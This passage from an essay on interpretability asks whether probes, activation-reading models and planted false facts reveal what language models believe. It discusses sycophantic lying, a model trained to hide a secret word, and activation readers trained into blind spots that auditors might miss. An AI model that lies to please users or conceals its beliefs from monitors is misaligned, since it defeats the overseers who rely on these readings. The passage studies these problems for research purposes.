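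The same probes scored only about 0.55 at detecting sycophantic lies. To elicit these, Ying and colleagues asked the model a science question, then asked it again after a user had claimed relevant expertise and stated a preferred answer. They counted the model as lying if it switched to the user's answer. Some of these switches may have been sincere, since the opinion of a user with a doctorate in mathematics is some evidence about a maths question. If so, a probe was right not to flag them as lies. The experimenters could test whether a switch was sincere by asking the model to use the answer in a task where the user's opinion didn't matter.

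A probe trained on all the kinds of statement together, including the sycophantic ones, scored highly on every kind. So one direction separates the researchers' true and false labels in every case they tried, but finding it required examples from each case. Someone looking for a new kind of lie wouldn't have labelled examples of it, either to train a probe or to check one trained on the old kinds.

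Even an accurate probe may add little to what can be learned from a model's outputs. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) tried to predict when a Qwen model and a Llama model would answer wrongly, first from information about their outputs and then with their activations as well. On multiple-choice questions, adding the activations raised the prediction score by 0.03 for Qwen and 0.06 for Llama. On questions about whether certain identifiers existed in a database, the gain was 0.004 or less, partly because the output information already predicted errors almost perfectly.

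Question difficulty can also make a probe look better than it is. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that activations in small models improved predictions of correctness by about 3 percentage points or less over features of the prompt, such as question difficulty. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that activations early in a model's reasoning added little across different questions once the baseline included difficulty. But they helped to distinguish right from wrong answers to the *same* question, where difficulty can't be the explanation.

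The probes in these experiments predict mistakes, which isn't quite the same as reading beliefs. A model that firmly believes Sydney is the capital of Australia will answer wrongly, but its internal states need not mark the answer as an error. A probe could therefore be poor at predicting mistakes because the model believes its wrong answers.

A newer approach, described in *Activation Oracles* (2025), trains a language model as a reader that answers questions in words about another model's activations. The reader's prompt contains the activations in place of certain tokens, followed by a question. The researchers tested whether readers could recover a secret word from a model trained to hide it, or biographical facts added by further training. Unlike a standard probe, a reader doesn't need separate training for each property of interest.

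But the reader's answers are also the output of a language model. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that further training can give such readers blind spots for particular concepts. If an auditor asks whether a model's activations represent a secret word and the reader answers no, she needs to know that the reader can recognise that word when it is known to be present.

### Four standards for a belief inside a model

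Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for deciding whether an internal state is enough like a belief. A state can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree.

*Accuracy* requires the state to be right about most things that the model should know. This is partly because true beliefs should help explain why a model does well at its tasks, and a state that is usually wrong can't explain that. But researchers can test accuracy only on settled questions, where being true coincides with many other properties, such as being easy to verify online. Similarly, in the code example, "this code is correct" coincides with "the engineer would pass this code" on every snippet the engineer marked. A probe trained on those marks could detect either property, so looking inside the model doesn't automatically avoid the difficulty in the impossibility theorem.

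*Coherence* requires the readings to fit together. If a model's state registers that the cup is to the right of the dog, it should also register that the dog is to the left of the cup. A method that works for "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author" should also work when "and" joins the two sentences. Researchers can test coherence without knowing which claims are true. For example, they can check that exactly one of "the number of stars in the Milky Way is even" and "the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd" is read as true. But coherence doesn't show that the readings measure belief either, since readings of what is true in some imagined world would be just as coherent.

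*Uniformity* requires one method of reading the state to work across topics. A researcher could then test a probe on cities and numbers and use it to find out what a model thinks about a job candidate. Herrmann and Levinstein require uniformity mainly because it makes the state useful to us. A model that represented truth differently for every topic might still have beliefs in some sense, but no single state would represent them.

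*Use* requires the model to rely on the state as one relies on a belief. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's imagined tests, a model advises someone about to go out in the rain who could take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The model recommends the umbrella. The researchers then find the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry", push them along the truth direction towards falsehood, and ask again. If the model now recommends the newspaper, this is evidence that the state was guiding its advice.

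Testing this last standard requires behavioural evidence, because showing that a model uses a state means changing the state and observing what the model does differently. This raises Chisholm's problem again. A model that wants its user to stay dry should stop recommending an umbrella once it loses the belief that umbrellas keep people dry, while a model that wants its user to get wet might start recommending one. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that we don't understand how a model's beliefs combine with everything else that shapes its output, so we often can't predict how its behaviour will change.

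A state can be easy to read and yet have little effect on what a model does. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced which parts of two small models contributed to a probe's score for a concept and which contributed to the output. Removing the parts that mattered only to the score made the score collapse but usually left the output unchanged, while removing the parts that mattered only to the output always changed the output and hardly affected the score.

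Ying and colleagues found a similar split among truth directions. Pushing activations along a direction specific to one subject made the model more confident in right answers than in wrong ones. Pushing them along the general direction, which worked for every subject, made its answers slightly worse. In this experiment, the most uniform direction therefore did badly on use. One possible explanation is that several narrower states determine the model's answers, and any of them also produces activity along the general direction as a by-product.

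### Planting a false fact and looking for it inside

Researchers can compare internal and behavioural evidence more directly if they plant a belief themselves. Slocum and colleagues gave models false facts, then tested how the models behaved and used probes to look for the facts inside the models.

They first trained standard truth probes on the altered models' activations, using general-knowledge questions unrelated to the planted facts. They then gave each model a question about a planted fact with either the true or the false answer attached. If the fact was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, for example, they counted it as planted only if the probe classified 450°F as true and 350°F as false.

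In a harder test, the researchers planted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 true facts that they hadn't planted. They trained an adversarial probe to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 facts, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each fact. If the model's activations still distinguished planted falsehoods from its real knowledge, the probe had a good chance of finding the difference. The planted true facts were a control, because without them the probe might only have learned to recognise planted facts.

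| How the researchers planted the falsehood | Behaviour | Standard probe | Adversarial probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive prompt | Used it in tasks, but often gave it up when challenged | Mostly classified it as true | Usually detected it |
| Edits to the weights | Mostly failed to use it | Gave little sign of it | Usually detected it |
| Training documents, plausible recent event | Used and defended it | Classified it as true | Often failed to detect it |
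| Training documents, subtle technical error | Mostly used and defended it | Mostly classified it as true | Usually detected it |
| Training documents, blatant absurdity | Used it less, and often gave it up | Classified it as true less often | Detected it |

The two kinds of evidence agree best at the extremes. One plausible claim was that Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025. This date fell after the model's training data ended, so nothing in that data contradicted the claim. The model behaved as if it were true, and the adversarial probe could not distinguish such claims from real knowledge. With absurd claims, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, the model's behaviour was unreliable and its activations also revealed that the claim was false.

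The results are more puzzling for models that received a false fact in the prompt. The standard probe classified the planted fact as true and the real one as false, just as it did for models trained on documents. An observer with only this probe would have concluded that these models believed the planted fact, but many gave it up when challenged. If such probes detect what is right for the context, as the Frodo example suggests, we would expect this result from a model that is playing along.

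A model trained to believe a subtle technical error, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane, generally behaved as if it did, but the adversarial probe could usually pick out such facts. Slocum and colleagues warn against concluding that the model secretly knows they are false. They found that an adversarial probe was using features connected with hypothetical scenarios and with how normal a text was. The invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, so the probe may have detected that the model learned the fact from unusually excited text. A person might likewise remember an astonishing fact differently from a dull one and believe both.

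The models' behaviour gives some evidence that such beliefs are sincere. Slocum and colleagues had another model, Qwen 3 32B, reason for longer about some planted facts and encouraged it to look for contradictions. The extra reasoning hardly reduced its agreement with the planted facts. In one case it noted that 350°F is common advice for baking cakes, but still settled on 450°F. Researchers could test for secret disbelief more directly by weakening the feature that the adversarial probe detects. If the model then defended the methane claim more firmly or applied it more widely, the feature would look like a doubt. If nothing changed, it would look more like a trace of how the model learned the fact.

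Retraining a model can also make a probe misleading, because it may shift the model's activations without changing what the model believes. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) used probes as a second way of measuring beliefs that researchers had trained into models. The researchers fitted the probes once, froze them and applied them to retrained versions, while checking how far the readings drifted. Fitting a new probe to each version would avoid the problem of shifted activations, but any difference between versions might then come from the probes.

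### Should interpretation start inside the model?

Herrmann and Levinstein look inside language models partly because they think behaviour provides too little evidence to identify beliefs. A researcher can promise a model money for accurate forecasts, but she can't pay it, and it might not care about money anyway. This argument is weaker than it was in 2024, because Smolin and Wilder have since predicted capable models' decisions from a single inferred degree of belief, without paying the models anything. But those decisions all concerned questions the models had no obvious reason to answer dishonestly.

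Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, sets the more ambitious goal of explaining AI systems' mechanisms in terms of their attitudes to propositions. This requires knowing more than which concepts are active, because a system in which "kill" and "humans" are both active might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". It also requires knowing the system's attitude to the proposition. A system might represent that members of some group are often refused loans because it believes this happens, or because it is trying to bring it about.

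Chalmers's long-term aim is *thought logging*, in which a program lists a system's important attitudes as they arise. For a chess program, the log might show a goal of winning, then a judgement, with a degree of belief of 0.8, that moving the queen to a certain square will win, and then a goal of making that move. The log would have to be selective because a complete one would be impossible. Anyone who believes that the bridge is open arguably also believes that the bridge is open or the moon is made of cheese, and so on without end.

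Chalmers takes inspiration from an exchange between Davidson and the philosopher David Lewis in the 1970s. Davidson's interpreter has only a speaker's behaviour as evidence. Lewis imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and has to work out what Karl believes, wants and means. Nobody could know this much about a person, but researchers have something close to it for a language model. Chalmers uses philosophical theories of representation to get from these facts to beliefs. Most of these theories rely on the conditions about information and use that Goldstein and Levinstein also apply.

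Chalmers acknowledges that present methods are far from this goal. Probes test only propositions that a researcher has thought of, need data labelled for truth, and can't obviously be extended to goals. Another method, the sparse autoencoder, breaks activations down into a huge list of features that no one has to specify beforehand. In one study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, it used 34 million features, of which only about 100 were active at a time. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers amplified it, Claude began talking about the bridge obsessively. But sparse autoencoders mostly find concepts, and a list of active concepts doesn't show how they combine into propositions.

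Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that research shouldn't start inside the model. One of their examples is the difference between believing something and merely accepting it, or treating it as good enough to act on. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across contexts, while acceptance can change with the practical stakes. Suppose the clinic's model treats a patient as ill. If it believes he is ill, telling it that the test has become more expensive shouldn't change that, but a normal blood result should. If it only accepts that he is ill because missing the disease would be dangerous, the price might matter. A probe trained on statements labelled true or false can't distinguish these cases.

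One could train a probe to separate belief from acceptance, using situations in which the stakes and the evidence vary independently. Friedman and Duede say that working out how to build such a dataset would itself be a research task. But the researchers would first have to know which situations produced belief and which produced only acceptance, and it's hard to see how they could learn this except from behaviour.

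Friedman and Duede also use an example from neuroscience. Weakly electric fish sense their surroundings through electric fields, and researchers studied how they responded to signals applied to the whole fish. By watching the fish hunt, researchers learned that such broad signals were mainly for communication, while prey produced narrow ones. When they applied narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed. Similarly, Friedman and Duede want researchers to begin by observing language models while varying their prompts, instructions, tools and earlier conversation. They don't reject internal methods, but they think these will provide only part of the explanation, and not the largest part.

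The fish example supports starting with behaviour, but it doesn't show that behaviour is the better evidence throughout. Once the scientists knew what to look for, they learned something from the mechanism that they hadn't learned from the hunting alone. A probe could add to behavioural evidence in the same way for an evaluation simulator. Researchers could establish what a state does on code they understand, then use the probe to read that state on code they don't. But the state may not mean the same thing on unfamiliar code, and Ying and colleagues found that a probe can be nearly perfect on familiar material and close to useless on something new.

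### Whether internal facts settle what a belief is about

Another objection applies even if researchers know everything about a model's workings. The conference abstract *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* points out that incompatible interpretations may fit a system's internal organisation as well as its behaviour. If so, there may be no single correct thought log, and the program's output will depend partly on its designers' choices. The abstract concludes that we must either give up interpretationism or find stricter constraints that leave only one interpretation.

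Facts outside the system may supply some of the missing constraints. But many philosophers think that what a belief is about depends on the believer's environment, in which case internal measurements alone can't determine it. In Hilary Putnam's thought experiment, a distant planet has a liquid that looks and tastes like water but is chemically different. A person there could be just like Ines inside and still have beliefs about that liquid rather than about water. Chalmers replies that an interpreter can include facts about the environment where they're available. Otherwise she can describe the belief more cautiously, as being about "the clear liquid around here", which is usually enough to explain what the system does.

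Some ambiguities about what an internal state represents matter more than others. People who rely on the code-checking model need to know whether a certain state stands for "this code works" or "the engineer will pass this code", even if they don't need a unique description of everything the model represents. Researchers can tell these two apart by making changes that should affect only one. If they repair a fault that the engineer would have missed, a state about the code should change, but a state about the engineer's verdict shouldn't. Giving the unchanged code to a more skilled engineer should have the opposite effect, as long as the model believes that the engineer has changed.

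This wouldn't exclude every rival interpretation, such as "most experts would say this code works". But if the researchers found a state that changed only with the code, and it indicated a fault while the model answered "correct", they would have evidence of a belief that the answer did not reveal. To show that the model used this state, they would still have to alter it and find that the model then acted differently on some task, such as choosing which of two programs to run.
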